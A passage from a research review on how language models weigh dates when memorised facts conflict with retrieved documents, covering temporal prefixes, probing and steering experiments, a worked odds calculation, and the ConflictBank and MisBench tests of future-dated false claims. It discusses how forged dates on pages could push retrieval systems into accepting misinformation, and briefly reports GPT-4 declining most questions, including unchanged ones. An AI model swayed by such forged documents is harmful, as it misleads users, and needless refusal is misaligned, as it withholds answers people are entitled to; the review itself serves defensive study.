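where pᵢ is the probability of the *i*-th city or country. Entropy is zero when a model puts all its probability on one city. It reaches its maximum, about 7.6 bits for 200 cities if the logarithm is to base 2, when every city is equally likely.

An older T5 model trained on Wikipedia had low entropy for every kind of query and every year, so it was confident even about next year's host city. In both the Uniform and the Temporal model, entropy rose with the year and was highest for frequently changing facts and lowest for permanent ones. The Uniform model got this order right without year prefixes, and seems to have learned it from training on several years of news. The prefixes kept the Temporal model's entropy nearly flat for rarely changing and permanent facts until 2022, after which it rose even for the locations of landmarks.

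This is weak evidence, because the test used only 86 queries, which the researchers wrote themselves. Entropy also depends on how many answers are plausible, and there are more countries than cities with an American football team. The test does not separate this effect from the model's lack of knowledge.

These results suggest one way a late date could make a model favour a retrieved document. Wu and colleagues found that models follow a page more often when they are less confident in their own answer. If a late year lowers a model's confidence in the office-holder it remembers, the model may be more likely to accept the name on a page. Dhingra and colleagues did not test this, and in their experiment the late year was attached to the question, not to a document.

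### From stored facts to retrieved documents

This experiment isolates the date better than many tests with documents do, because the sentence about Ronaldo is the same for 2012 and 2019. Only the prefix changes, so only the prefix can explain the change in the Temporal model's answer. But the year in the prefix is the time the question is about, whereas in a RAG system the question is usually about today and the date belongs to a document whose claim may contradict what the model memorised. None of the tests included such a document, so the results cannot give a memorization ratio or show that a model answers from dated text rather than from its own knowledge.

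The Temporal model also had little opportunity to learn that text with a late date can be false. Its prefixes came from the publication dates of news pages, which are mostly accurate, and its training included no false claims labelled with a late year. A model that has learned to connect "year: 2018" with what was true in 2018 might treat that prefix as equally reliable on a false page. This is a guess, since the experiment did not test it.

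Publication dates are only a rough guide to when a statement was true. About 3.9% of the CustomNews sentences mention a year between 2010 and 2018, and 2.1% mention the year of publication. For the remaining 96% or so, the prefix adds a year that the sentence lacks, and that year is sometimes wrong.

In their survey *It's High Time*, Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) describe several later models that build on this approach and take timestamps as input during training, including TempoBERT and BiTimeBERT. They discuss these models separately from retrieval systems that use dates to find better documents. They judge that most of the date-trained models still depend on a fixed body of text and have trouble with vague expressions of time.

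Like the Yearly models, *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a query's date to decide which stored knowledge may contribute to the answer. Faro, Fan and colleagues trained separate models from scratch on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024. When a query carries a date, their system switches off every model whose slice ends after that date and combines the predictions of the others, so no later text influences the answer. Dhingra and colleagues could not guarantee this because all their models began from the same T5. The best variant of TiMoE reduced errors caused by knowledge of the future by up to 15%.

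### Asking an ordinary model about a given year

Most language models train on web text without year prefixes, but the text contains many dates, so a model can still learn which facts go with which years. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, found signs of this in several such models. They identified attention heads, which they call temporal heads, that mainly handle facts tied to a particular time. Disabling these heads made the models worse at recalling such facts.

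Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, examined the effect on answers. They used Wikipedia tables to build 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023, and asked them without mentioning a year. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers best matched those for 2019. Its largest version had an F1 of 17.2 against the answers for 2022, and 55.9 when the researchers gave credit for an answer that had been right in any year since 2000. Many of the model's answers had therefore been correct at some time since 2000 but were wrong for 2022.

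The researchers then added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to the end of each question and put five worked examples with 2022 answers before it. This raised F1 for 2022 from 17.2 to 27.4, while the score for answers that were correct in any year fell slightly, to 54.1. The prompt therefore changed which answers the model gave, without increasing the number that had ever been correct. A 2021 version of the prompt had its largest effect on the 2021 answers, as the table shows.

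| Prompt | F1 for 2021 answers | F1 for 2022 answers |
|---|---|---|
| No year | 19.8 | 17.2 |
| Year and examples for 2021 | 25.9 | 19.7 |
| Year and examples for 2022 | 23.9 | 27.4 |

Moving the target by one year changed which answers the model favoured. The five examples changed along with the year, though, so these figures do not show the effect of changing the year alone.

The team also changed the model's default year by fine-tuning it. After fine-tuning on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers, Llama 2 scored 27.9 for 2022 on new questions that contained no date. Fine-tuning on answers from randomly chosen years did not generally produce this shift, so training on the question format cannot explain it. Fine-tuning for 2010 multiplied the score for that year by 2.8.

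The model was easiest to align with 2019, three years before its training ended. Zhao and colleagues suspect that too little text about the latest facts had accumulated by the end of training. This qualifies Dhingra and colleagues' account of forgetting, in which a model covers the distant past poorly. A model may also have thin coverage of the months just before its training cutoff, and users asking about the present most need facts from those months.

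Llama 2 is now several generations old. Nobody outside Meta, its developer, knew exactly what text it was trained on, so when it failed to give a 2022 answer, Zhao and colleagues could not tell whether it had stored the answer but not used it or had never learned it.

### When the older fact is the default

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tried to separate those two cases. They use the term parametric temporal conflict for a model that prefers an outdated answer although it has also stored the newer one. For a question *q*, an older answer, a newer answer and a cue *c* that mentions a date, the definition has two conditions:

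P(older | q) > P(newer | q)

P(newer | q, c) ≫ P(older | q, c).

The model ranks the older answer higher when the question has no date, and the newer one clearly higher when it has one. For example, the undated question might be "Who is the head of government of" some country, while the dated version begins "As of 2021, who was", with a date from the newer leader's term.

The researchers collected 8,746 changes of office between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, head coaches and chairpersons. They used automatic checks to ensure that each successor had directly followed the predecessor, and that the predecessor had served long enough to appear in training text. They tested four open models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen-2.5. All were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions or hold conversations.

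A knowledge-recovery filter removes cases in which a model seems never to have learned the newer name. It keeps a case only if the average log probability per token of that name, given the dated question, is at least −3, or a typical probability of about 5% per token (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). The filter kept 28.2% of the cases for the smallest model and 66.1% for Llama. This threshold is lenient, since a three-token name can pass with a total probability of about 1 in 8,000, so passing does not show that the model knows the name well.

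Temporal conflicts occurred in 4.1% of the cases that passed for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, 7.1% for Qwen-2.5-7B, 8.5% for Mistral and 10.3% for Llama. The models differ in training data and cutoff as well as size, so the increase cannot be attributed to size. Conflicts were most common for heads of state and, in the three larger models, for changes in 2020 and 2021.

With the plain question, the models favoured the older name in 53% to 54% of all cases. The identified conflicts account for only about 2% to 13% of those cases, depending on the model. In the rest, either the newer name did not pass the filter or the model did not rank it first even with the dated question. An outdated answer is therefore some evidence that a model lacks the newer fact, but not proof.

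The researchers next tried two other prompts on the conflict cases. Putting "In 2021:" or another suitable date before the plain question made the newer name win in 61% to 81% of them. The rate is high partly because a case counted as a conflict only if a differently worded date had already made the newer name win. The shorter cue's failure in the other 19% to 39% is more surprising. Asking these models for the current, most up-to-date fact, without giving a date, worked much less well, succeeding in only 15% to 42% of the cases.

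All of these figures compare the probabilities of two given names. When Hossain and colleagues let the models write freely, the models often produced a definition or something else that was not a name, and no method consistently produced the newer name. A newer fact that can be recovered by comparing probabilities may therefore still not appear in an answer.

Newer facts stored in a model's weights also make RAG experiments harder to interpret. Suppose a model names the older office-holder from memory, then switches to the newer one after reading a page from 2021. It may have taken the newer name from the page, or the page and its date may have triggered recall of a fact it had already stored. An experimenter can avoid this ambiguity by using an invented answer or a real one from after the training cutoff.

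### Changing the answer inside the model

Hossain and colleagues also intervened in the models' internal calculations. Each layer of a model passes on a vector of numbers for every token, known as the residual stream. The researchers ran a model on the dated question, copied the last token's vector at one layer, and inserted it at the same place while the model processed the plain question. At the most effective layer, this changed the preferred name in 72% to 85% of the conflict cases. The effective layers were in the upper part of each model, roughly where Fouilhé and colleagues had seen the remembered answer and the answer in the text separate.

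A copied vector contains everything about the dated question, so the team also tried a simpler edit. For each conflict case they subtracted the vector for the plain question from the vector for the dated one, and then averaged these differences over cases about the same kind of office. The average, Δ, represents the typical effect of adding a date. They added a multiple of Δ to the vector for the plain question,

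h′ = h + αΔ,

where *h* is the original vector and α sets the strength. As a control, they added a vector of the same length that pointed in a random direction. If any push of that size were enough to upset the older answer, the two edits would succeed equally often.

| Model | Conflict cases | Date before question | Instruction to be current | Targeted edit | Random edit of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
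| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 101 | 61.4% | 41.6% | 51.5% | 25.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 248 | 78.2% | 27.8% | 61.7% | 17.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 481 | 79.4% | 15.4% | 29.3% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 596 | 80.5% | 19.3% | 38.2% | 31.2% |

The percentages are the share of conflict cases in which the newer name scored higher than the older one. In the Qwen models the targeted edit worked at least twice as often as the random one, which is good evidence that the direction matters. The difference was only 5 points in Mistral and 7 in Llama. Random edits changed 18% to 31% of the answers, so in many of these cases the older name cannot have scored much higher than the newer one.

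The preference also has no single location. Adding Δ at an early layer, where copying the vector had almost no effect, worked at least as well on new cases as adding it at the layer where copying worked best. The edit would be hard to use in practice because it changed 15% to 22% of the answers to control questions, which had no conflict, and the researchers could not reliably detect which questions had one. Their detector, which read the same internal vectors, scored between 0.47 and 0.66 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They present the edit as a way to study the preference and do not recommend using it in practice. Stating a date worked better in all four models.

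### Telling a model what year it is

A prompt can also state the present date, as in "The current year is 2026". This could help a model recognise a future-dated document, though it doesn't specify what period a question is about. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* that such a statement can change the year a model names without changing the year its grammar implies.

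They measured the second of these with openings such as "In 2015 there". Continuing with "was" or "were" implies that 2015 is past, while "is", "are" or "will" implies that it is present or future. The implied current year is the first year for which the present and future forms together are more probable than the past forms. In 13 base models, this year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data.

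The researchers then gave models a "current year" to assume, trying every year from 1900 to 2250. OLMo2-1B, a small model they had fine-tuned with a statement of the year in its instructions, named the right year in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses matched the stated year in only 1.7%. The year its tenses implied always stayed between 2019 and 2030. Without that fine-tuning, the model named the right year only about half the time.

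Newer models gave mixed results. Qwen3.5-9B named every stated year correctly, but its tenses matched the year in only 1.1% of cases. The larger Qwen3.5-27B also named every year correctly, and its tenses matched in 53.3% of cases, the best tense result among the models tested. Gemma 3 27B did poorly on both, with 29.6% for years and 25.6% for tenses. The test is strict, because only an exact match counts and most of the target years are far from anything an operator would write. It also measures verb forms, and a model that gets the tenses wrong might still use the stated date properly when judging a document.

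A model that correctly repeats the date in its instructions may still treat that year as the future in other ways. Van Adrichem and colleagues moved the implied year close to the target by editing the weights directly, but the edit barely changed the year the model named. To find out whether a model compares a document's date with today's, an experimenter therefore has to vary both dates and look at the answers, not just ask the model what year it is.

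## When a later date is a good reason to change an answer

A model can be right to follow a page because of its late date. If a company may well have changed its chief executive since the model's training ended, a recent page deserves more weight than an old one. To judge whether a model is using dates sensibly or being too trusting, it helps to work out what a careful reader with the same memory and the same page would do.

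### Supersession and correction

When a page correctly contradicts a remembered fact, either the fact has changed or the memory was wrong. Computer scientists who study how a database should absorb new information call the first case update and the second revision. Katsuno and Mendelzon clarified the distinction in 1991, according to *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024). *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* gives the example of a database that lists Table 7 in Office 1 and then receives the fact that it is in Office 2. This is an update if the old entry was true until somebody moved the table, and a revision if the table never moved and the old entry was always false.

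A longer gap since the reader last checked gives people more time to move the table, so the original entry is more likely to have become outdated. The gap does not change the chance that the entry was wrong from the start. Often the new evidence alone does not show which of the two happened. In *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates*, a reasoner believes that the bird Tweety has a broken wing, then finds that it does not. The reasoner cannot tell whether the wing has healed or was never broken.

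Designers of memory stores for AI agents have to handle the same distinction. The store in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) keeps superseded facts, with the dates when each was true and a pointer to its replacement. Such a store could still name Tim Cook when asked about 2020. A corrected error should not be kept this way, because it was never true. Treating a permanent fact as changeable can also do damage. In a test described in *Ground Truth First* (2026), a system filed a permanent allergy under a general health-status heading, and a later entry about a passing cold superseded it.

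### Weighing a dated page against memory

The following calculation is an illustration and not a result from the literature. Let *h* be the chance that a fact changes in any one year, and *d* the number of years from the training cutoff to the document date. The fact survives *d* years unchanged with probability (1 − h)ᵈ, so the chance that it has changed by the document date is

c = 1 − (1 − h)ᵈ.

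Let *r* be the probability that the document gives the value that was true on its date, and suppose that the fact could have taken any of *N* other values. For the document's value to be right, the fact must have changed (probability c) to this particular value (1/N), and the document must be accurate (r). For the remembered value to be right, the fact must have stayed the same (1 − c), and the document must be wrong (1 − r) and have hit on this wrong value out of N (1/N). Dividing the first product by the second removes N and gives the odds of the document's value against the remembered one:

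odds = c·r / ((1 − c)(1 − r)).

Take a fact with h = 0.25, such as a post that changes hands about every four years, and a document with r = 0.9. If the document is dated two years after the cutoff, c is 0.4375 and the odds are 7 to 1 for the new answer. If the same document is dated about five weeks after the cutoff (d = 0.1), c is about 0.028 and the odds are about 1 to 4. A careful reader would therefore adopt the new answer only if the document had the later date. The table gives the odds for other dates and levels of accuracy, all for h = 0.25.

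| Years from cutoff to document date | Chance of change | Odds if r = 0.5 | Odds if r = 0.9 | Odds if r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8% | 0.03 | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.33 | 3 | 33 |
| 2 | 44% | 0.78 | 7 | 77 |
| 5 | 76% | 3.2 | 29 | 318 |

The odds pass 1 when c is greater than 1 − r, that is, when the fact is more likely to have changed than the page is to be wrong. With h = 0.25 and r = 0.9, this happens a little over four months after the cutoff.

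If there are many possible values, the page's answer in this example has a probability of about 80%, the remembered answer 11%, and all others together 9%. The probability of the page's answer is lower than the 87.5% that odds of 7 to 1 would suggest, because the fact may have changed to a value other than the one the page gives.

The formula assumes that the date is genuine, that the yearly chance of change is constant, and that nothing has changed again between the document date and the question. It also assumes that wrong values have the same distribution as new ones. Honest mistakes often break this last assumption, because a careless writer is more likely to repeat the old chief executive's name than to invent a new one. An unfamiliar name on an honest page is therefore stronger evidence of a real change than the formula implies. This doesn't apply to forged pages, because a forger chooses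 the false name deliberately.

The strongest assumption is that memory was right at the cutoff. If it was right only with probability *m*, the formula needs 1 − m(1 − c) in place of c, and m(1 − c) in place of 1 − c. For a birthplace, h is 0, so c is 0 for every date, and a reader with a perfect memory should never accept a different birthplace. With m = 0.8 and r = 0.9, the odds are 2.25 to 1 in favour of the page, whether it dates from last week or from five years after the cutoff, so a correction can be well founded even when the date adds no support for it.

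The value of m may be well below 1 for changeable facts. Zhao and colleagues found that many of Llama 2's answers were already out of date at its cutoff. A reader whose memory is this outdated should accept new values sooner than the table suggests.

### Forged dates and dates after today

A forger who can write any date on a page gains most from a late date when the fact is changeable. In the example above, moving the date from five weeks to two years after the cutoff raises the odds from 0.26 to 7. For a fact with a 1% chance of changing each year, the same move raises them only from 0.01 to 0.18, so the reader still keeps the remembered answer. Attackers also target facts that cannot change. If a late date makes a model more likely to accept a false birthplace, its answers don't reflect the chance of change as a careful reader's would.

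The reader has to judge *r* separately from the date, because a forger chooses both the date and the text. Treating a recent date as a sign of a good source would count it twice, once in *c* and again in *r*. Better evidence about *r* includes who published the page and whether independent sources agree. Such evidence often matters more than the date. If chief executives change about once in ten years, the chance that Apple has a new one seven months after the January cutoff is only about 6%. The odds that a page naming John Ternus is right are then about 0.6 to 1 if *r* is 0.9, and 6.3 to 1 if *r* is 0.99. A model could therefore reasonably reject the true report if it came from a source with an *r* of 0.9.

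The calculation fails for pages dated after today. A reader who ignores today's date would give a page dated five years after the cutoff odds of 29 to 1, and a later page even higher odds. But if today is only nine months after the cutoff, the page cannot be an honest report, and the extra years do not make it more likely that the fact has changed by now. The impossible date is also a reason to lower r. A careful reader should therefore be more willing to switch as the document date gets closer to today, but less willing if the date is later than today.

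Dates before the cutoff need different treatment, since a page from 2010 that names Steve Jobs as Apple's chief executive was accurate when written but is now out of date. Models capture some of this timing. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) reports that models gave a fact the highest probability for dates within the period when it was true, and gradually lower probabilities for dates further outside it.

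### Estimating how long facts last

To use this reasoning, a system needs to estimate how quickly a fact changes. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained models to predict how long a fact will stay true. For example, "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens" stays true for four years. The models learned from dated Wikidata facts and from news sentences that mention durations, such as the length of a footballer's contract. On facts from real search queries, 65% of the predictions were within three years of the true duration, compared with 11% for a baseline that always predicted the average. The mean error was still over eight years.

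Zhang and Choi then used these predictions to adjust the confidence of question-answering models trained on answers from 2018. By 2021, 157 of the 322 test questions had a new answer, which implies a yearly chance of change of about 20% if the rate was constant. Answering from memory, T5 got 36.0% of the questions right when graded against the 2018 answers but only 17.4% against the 2021 answers. They multiplied its confidence in each answer by 1 − c, the predicted probability that the fact would stay the same over the three-year gap.

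This cut the average difference between confidence and accuracy from 0.265 to 0.131 for T5, and from 0.433 to 0.235 for a system that searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The reductions are 51% and 46%, and the second is below the 50–60% that the paper's introduction gives for the two systems. Most of the improvement came from lower confidence overall. When the researchers lowered the confidence of every answer by the same amount, with the same total reduction, the differences fell to 0.180 and 0.259.

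Duration estimates were also useful for deciding when to search. One system searched a 2021 copy of Wikipedia when a fact was at least 50% likely to have changed, and otherwise answered from memory. It searched for 45.7% of the questions and answered 20.5% correctly, slightly more than the 19.6% it would have got by always searching. GPT-4 was much more cautious, declining to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had changed but also 79% of those whose answers had not.

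Zhang and Choi's method and a constant *h* both ignore when a fact began, even though a president in the last month of a term is far more likely to leave office soon than one who has just arrived. Later work allows more varied patterns. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) uses survival functions, which give the probability that a fact still holds at each age. These can fall at different speeds for different kinds of fact, and the simplest example is (1 − h)ᵈ. *Chronocept* (2025) describes a statement's period of validity with a distribution that can be skewed towards earlier or later times.

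How often an answer changes can depend on circumstances. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) give the example of the leader of the Olympic medal table, which may change often during the Games but not between them. They sorted 4,031 questions into 12 classes by the expected time until the answer changes, from within an hour to never. The best of six open models, Gemma 3 27B, chose the right class for 52% of the questions and came within one class for 79%. Another language model had produced the class labels, and human judges agreed with 76% of a sample of them, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

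Gemma had more trouble when the researchers put the same question in two contexts that called for different classes. It was right in 46.7% of the first contexts and 45.1% of the second, but it gave the right answer in both for only 14.8% of the questions. If the two results had been independent, that figure would have been about 21%. It seems the model tended to keep its first estimate when the circumstances changed.

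### Whether models accept changes to changeable facts more readily

If models followed the careful reader's reasoning, they would accept a new value more readily for a fact that can change. Marjanović and colleagues found the opposite in *DYNAMICQA*, but Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *MuLan*. They compared 13 kinds of changeable fact with 12 kinds that have one fixed answer and 10 that have several, such as which countries border a given country. For each model, they selected facts it had answered correctly and with high confidence. They then wrote "Imagine that", followed by a false version of the fact, and asked the model to complete the fact again.

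Llama-2 gave the new value for 72.5% of the changeable facts and 56.6% of those with one fixed answer. Five of the six models gave the new value more often for changeable facts, while the original LLaMA showed the reverse. The selection makes it less likely that weak memories of changeable facts explain the result. However, "Imagine that" encourages a model to accept a claim, so giving the new value does not show that the model treated it as a real change.

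Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, repeated both experiments and got the same opposing results. They then applied each method to the other dataset. On the *MuLan* facts, models updated changeable facts more readily under both methods. On the *DYNAMICQA* facts, temporal facts were still harder to update in three of four models under *MuLan*'s method, and the fourth model showed almost no difference.

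The choice of facts therefore seems to matter more than the method. Of the 2,495 facts that *DYNAMICQA* classes as temporal, 1,369 had an edit count of only two, and some do not change, such as who directed a film. This weakens the earlier evidence that models resist changes to changeable facts. Results from larger models do not settle the question either. In Gemma 3 12B, passages changed the answer for 74.5% of *DYNAMICQA*'s static facts and 59.5% of its temporal ones, while on *MuLan* the two rates were almost equal. Dey and colleagues consider the question open.

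A model may also contain information about likely changes without using it in its answers. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to detect from the internal vectors of six models whether a fact had changed since training. The models could not have learned of these changes, so the classifier presumably relied on signs that a change was likely. It scored between 0.83 and 0.95, where guessing gives 0.5. Methods based on the models' uncertainty or on the correctness of their answers averaged between 0.49 and 0.57.

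On average, 31% of the outdated answers had higher confidence than the typical correct answer about an unchanged fact. A model's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a fact has changed, even though confidence fell for later years in the experiment by Dhingra and colleagues. When Elbadry's team removed a direction associated with outdated answers from Llama-2's internal vectors, none of the 300 answers they checked changed, so Llama-2 apparently made little use of that information when answering.

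## ConflictBank: false claims dated in the future

A careful reader trusts a page less if it is dated in the future. ConflictBank, a collection in which Su and colleagues attached future dates to false claims, is the most direct test of whether models do the same when a page disagrees with their memory. The models usually gave the false answer. However, the only model with exact figures gave it almost as often when the text had no future date, and the dated and undated texts differ in more than the date.

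### Building the false texts

Su and colleagues started with an April 2024 copy of Wikidata. Each entry links a subject to an object through a relation, for example Anne Hathaway to the Primetime Emmy Award through "received the award". They used the 100 most frequent relations and kept one entry for each pair of subject and relation, which gave about 2.9 million claims. They made three false versions of each claim by replacing the object with another of the same type. A misinformation claim changes only the object. A temporal claim also adds a future date or period, and a semantic claim also describes the subject as a different person or thing with the same name. The table shows the example they print in full.

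| Version | Claim | Style of the printed text |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Anne Hathaway, American actress, received a Primetime Emmy Award | Wikipedia |
| Misinformation | Anne Hathaway, American actress, received a Hugo Award | News |
| Temporal | Anne Hathaway, American actress, received a Hugo Award on 20 April 2033 | Book |
| Semantic | Anne Hathaway, American writer, received a Hugo Award | Book |

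Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote a passage in support of every claim, in the style of an encyclopedia, a news report or a book. The researchers first removed outputs with phrases typical of a refusal, such as "I apologize". This removed 6.1% of the passages for true claims, 9.1% for misinformation claims and 11.4% for temporal claims, so the model seems to have refused slightly more often when the claim had a future date. One program then checked that each passage supported its claim, and another checked that each false passage conflicted with the true one. This left 553,117 questions, each with one true passage and three false ones.

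ConflictBank tested twelve models from the Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 families, with between 0.5 billion and about 70 billion weights. For each model, it used only questions that the model answered correctly both without a passage and with the true passage. Each question was multiple choice, and the options were the remembered answer, the false answer, an unrelated answer and "uncertain". The model's answer was the option to which it gave the highest probability.

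### What the twelve models chose

When given only a false passage, all twelve models had memorization ratios below 50%, so they gave the false answer more often than the remembered one. The ratio was lower for temporal claims than for misinformation claims, and lowest for semantic claims. Taken at face value, these results mean that a model was more likely to accept that Hathaway won a Hugo Award in 2033 than that she had won one at an unstated time.

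The exact figures are for Llama-2-70B, with ratios of 9.45% for misinformation, 7.77% for temporal and 3.73% for semantic claims. They almost certainly come from the test with a single passage, although Su and colleagues attribute them to a second test, in which the model saw the false passage together with the true one. The figures are too low for the second test, where Su and colleagues report that every model's ratio was above 50%. They also report a ratio of 38.97% for Llama-2-70B in that test when the false passage came last. The order was random, so this happened about half the time, and the overall ratio could hardly have been below 19% even if the model had never given the remembered answer in the other half. The appendix has no table of results by model that would confirm which test the three figures come from.

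If they do, the future date was associated with a drop of only 1.7 percentage points. There was little room for a larger drop, since the misinformation passages' answer already accounted for more than 90% of the choices between the two answers. Changing the subject's description, which is unrelated to time, was associated with a drop of 5.7 points.

The order of the passages mattered much more in the second test. Llama-2-70B's ratio was 39% when the false passage came last, so it must have been at least about 61% when that passage came first for the overall ratio to be above 50%. Larger models also relied less on the remembered answer in this test. The ratio fell by 5.1 points from the 7-billion to the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and by another 6.4 points in the 70-billion version.

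The ratio leaves out "uncertain" answers, which a model might give if it detected that the date was impossible. The ratio therefore cannot show whether the future dates made the models answer "uncertain" more often.

### Why a claim about 2035 need not contradict memory

Two claims contradict each other only if they cover some of the same time and the relation allows just one value at a time. Let *s* be a subject, *r* a relation, *o* and *o′* two different objects, and *T* and *T′* the periods for which the claims are supposed to hold. Then

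(s, r, o, T) and (s, r, o′, T′) conflict only if r is exclusive and T ∩ T′ ≠ ∅.

A model's memory of a changeable fact covers a period that ends no later than its training cutoff, and the temporal claims are about later years, so both can be true. For example, Elon Musk could run Google in 2035 whoever ran it in 2024. Since Su and colleagues added the dates to avoid a clash between the text and the model's memory, it is odd to read the results as a contest between the two.

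ConflictBank also contains permanent facts, such as who directed a film. If a film came out in 1994, adding the year 2035 to a claim about its director does not make a different name more plausible. A careful reader would therefore treat future dates differently in claims about films and claims about who holds an office, but the published ratios combine the two.

Many other relations are not exclusive. People receive several awards, attend several universities and work for several employers, so Hathaway could have both an Emmy and a Hugo even without a date. The filtering did not remove such cases. The program that looked for conflicts was trained on Xie and colleagues' collection, in which conflicts did not depend on dates. Five volunteers checked 200 examples and found only one ambiguous, a passage that placed an engineer at a Czech university but also mentioned his real employer in Montreal.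 They apparently judged whether the passages gave different names, not whether both could be true.

The standard questions add to the difficulty because they do not mention a year. "Which award did Anne Hathaway receive?" is in the past tense, and 2033 has not happened yet, so someone who knows the current date should answer with the Emmy. But the prompt did not give the current date. A model that chose the Hugo might have ignored the passage's year, assumed that 2033 had already passed, or taken the question to be about the passage. Only the first is a failure to use the year at all, but all three lead to the same answer.

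In a further experiment, Su and colleagues added years to questions about temporal claims and descriptions of the subject to questions about semantic claims. With both a true and a false passage available, Llama-3-70B's ratio fell from 67.52% to 8.31%, averaged over the types of conflict. They infer that models trust outside text more when it is specific and detailed, but they had added the detail to the questions. If the question is which award Hathaway received in 2033, her earlier Emmy is not a competing answer. Only the passage about 2033 addresses the question, so choosing its answer is a sign of careful reading.

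A model's memory of who holds an office would also be poor evidence about such a distant year. If a post changes hands about once every four years, the chance of at least one change in ten years is about 94%. A model asked who will hold it in 2035 therefore has good reason not to name the present holder. But it shouldn't believe an invented report either, so "uncertain" would often be the best answer.

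### Differences other than the year

The temporal and misinformation passages about a subject contain the same false answer, but Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote them separately, from different instructions. For a misinformation passage in news style, Su and colleagues asked for a report that blended in fictional interviews, events and data. For a temporal passage, they asked for content that resembled facts and simulated a realistic future scenario, which gave the model a reason to explain how the new state of affairs came about.

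The Hathaway passages show the effect. In the news text, she wins a Hugo for her first novel "in a surprising turn of events". The temporal text, written as a book, prepares the reader for the change by describing her move from acting to fiction in 2032 before the award the following year. If the researchers assigned the styles at random, differences in style would average out over half a million questions, but the difference in instructions would remain because it affects every pair.

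The sample prompts in the appendix do not clarify what the models saw. Two have captions describing the temporal case, but neither prompt includes a future date. One contains the true passage about the Emmy, and the other contains an undated news report and a passage about a writer who won a Hugo in 2023. This may just be a layout error.

### Models that recognise the false text and still use it

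A later test suggests that a future date makes a text less credible to a model asked to judge it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced MisBench in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* It is a larger collection with the same three kinds of false claim, and the temporal ones again have future dates. It has 431,113 questions and more than 10 million texts in six styles. Some of the claims require two steps, such as finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace.

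In one test, ConflictBank showed a model a single false passage and asked whether it was misinformation. ConflictBank separated questions whose answers the model knew from those whose answers it didn't. For six of the twelve models, the table gives the share of passages about single-step claims that each correctly identified as false.

| Model | Undated, answer known | Undated, answer unknown | Future-dated, answer known | Future-dated, answer unknown |
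|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.4% | 88.2% | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.2% | 60.3% | 85.0% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 95.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.9% | 58.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.9% | 50.5% | 94.8% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 9.5% | 48.3% | 45.7% |

All twelve models identified the future-dated passages more often than the undated ones. For most models, knowing the right answer made little difference. Qwen2.5-14B scored 10 points lower on undated passages when it did not know the answer, but did equally well on future-dated passages whether or not it knew, so the clue must have been in the text. The impossible date is the obvious candidate, but the two types of passage were also separate pieces of writing, and other differences between them could have contributed. The test has no true passages, so it does not show how often a model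 would wrongly reject one. However, a general tendency to answer "yes" could not explain the gap between the two types.

The defence that Peng and colleagues propose also gives some support to this reading. It retrieves a description of the passage's subject from Wikipedia, has the model write its own account and then has it compare the two. This raised Llama-3-8B's detection of future-dated passages from 34.9% to 85.8%, but lowered Qwen2.5-14B's from 99.3% to 95.7%. Adding only the Wikipedia description lowered Qwen2.5-14B's rate further, to 91.0%. Facts about the subject may have drawn the model's attention away from the date, which alone was enough to reject the passage.

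In another test, the models answered a question after reading a single false passage. They could answer correctly without the passage, but with it the memorization ratio was below 20% for every model and every type of claim. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o could identify nearly all the future-dated passages as false, yet they still chose the false answer more often than the correct one. The multiple-choice questions were about the subject rather than the passage's credibility, so the models may have treated them as a reading exercise. The options also included "unsure" and "not in the option", which the ratio ignores, so GPT-4o may have given the false answer less often than the ratio implies. An operator who wants the model to take a passage's credibility into account probably has to instruct it to do so.

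The two collections gave different results for which claims models accept most readily. Su and colleagues found lower ratios for temporal claims than for misinformation claims. Peng and colleagues describe the models as most receptive to undated factual errors and semantic claims, which suggests that the temporal ratios were higher, though they published the ratios only as a chart. Model size also had opposite effects when models were given one true and one false passage, with larger models favouring the true one more strongly in MisBench and less strongly in ConflictBank. If the effect of a future date reverses between two sets of texts built on the same plan, it is probably small compared with the effects of wording and of the choice of model.

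MisBench seems to suggest the opposite in its appendix, where it reports that temporal misinformation had the greatest impact across topics, with figures for Llama-3-8B between 21% and 52%. Those figures look like detection rates, since the model's overall detection rate was 35%. If so, a higher figure means that the model recognised more of the false passages, so the misinformation had less impact.

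### When the future-dated answer is the right one

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues reused temporal items from ConflictBank in ContextConflict, the test of conflicts between documents on which seven models fell short. They added an explicit timestamp to each text and had GPT-5 write questions that usually name a year. Two people checked every resulting item. Under their rules, every text in a temporal conflict is true at its own time, and a model must work out which one applies to the year in the question.

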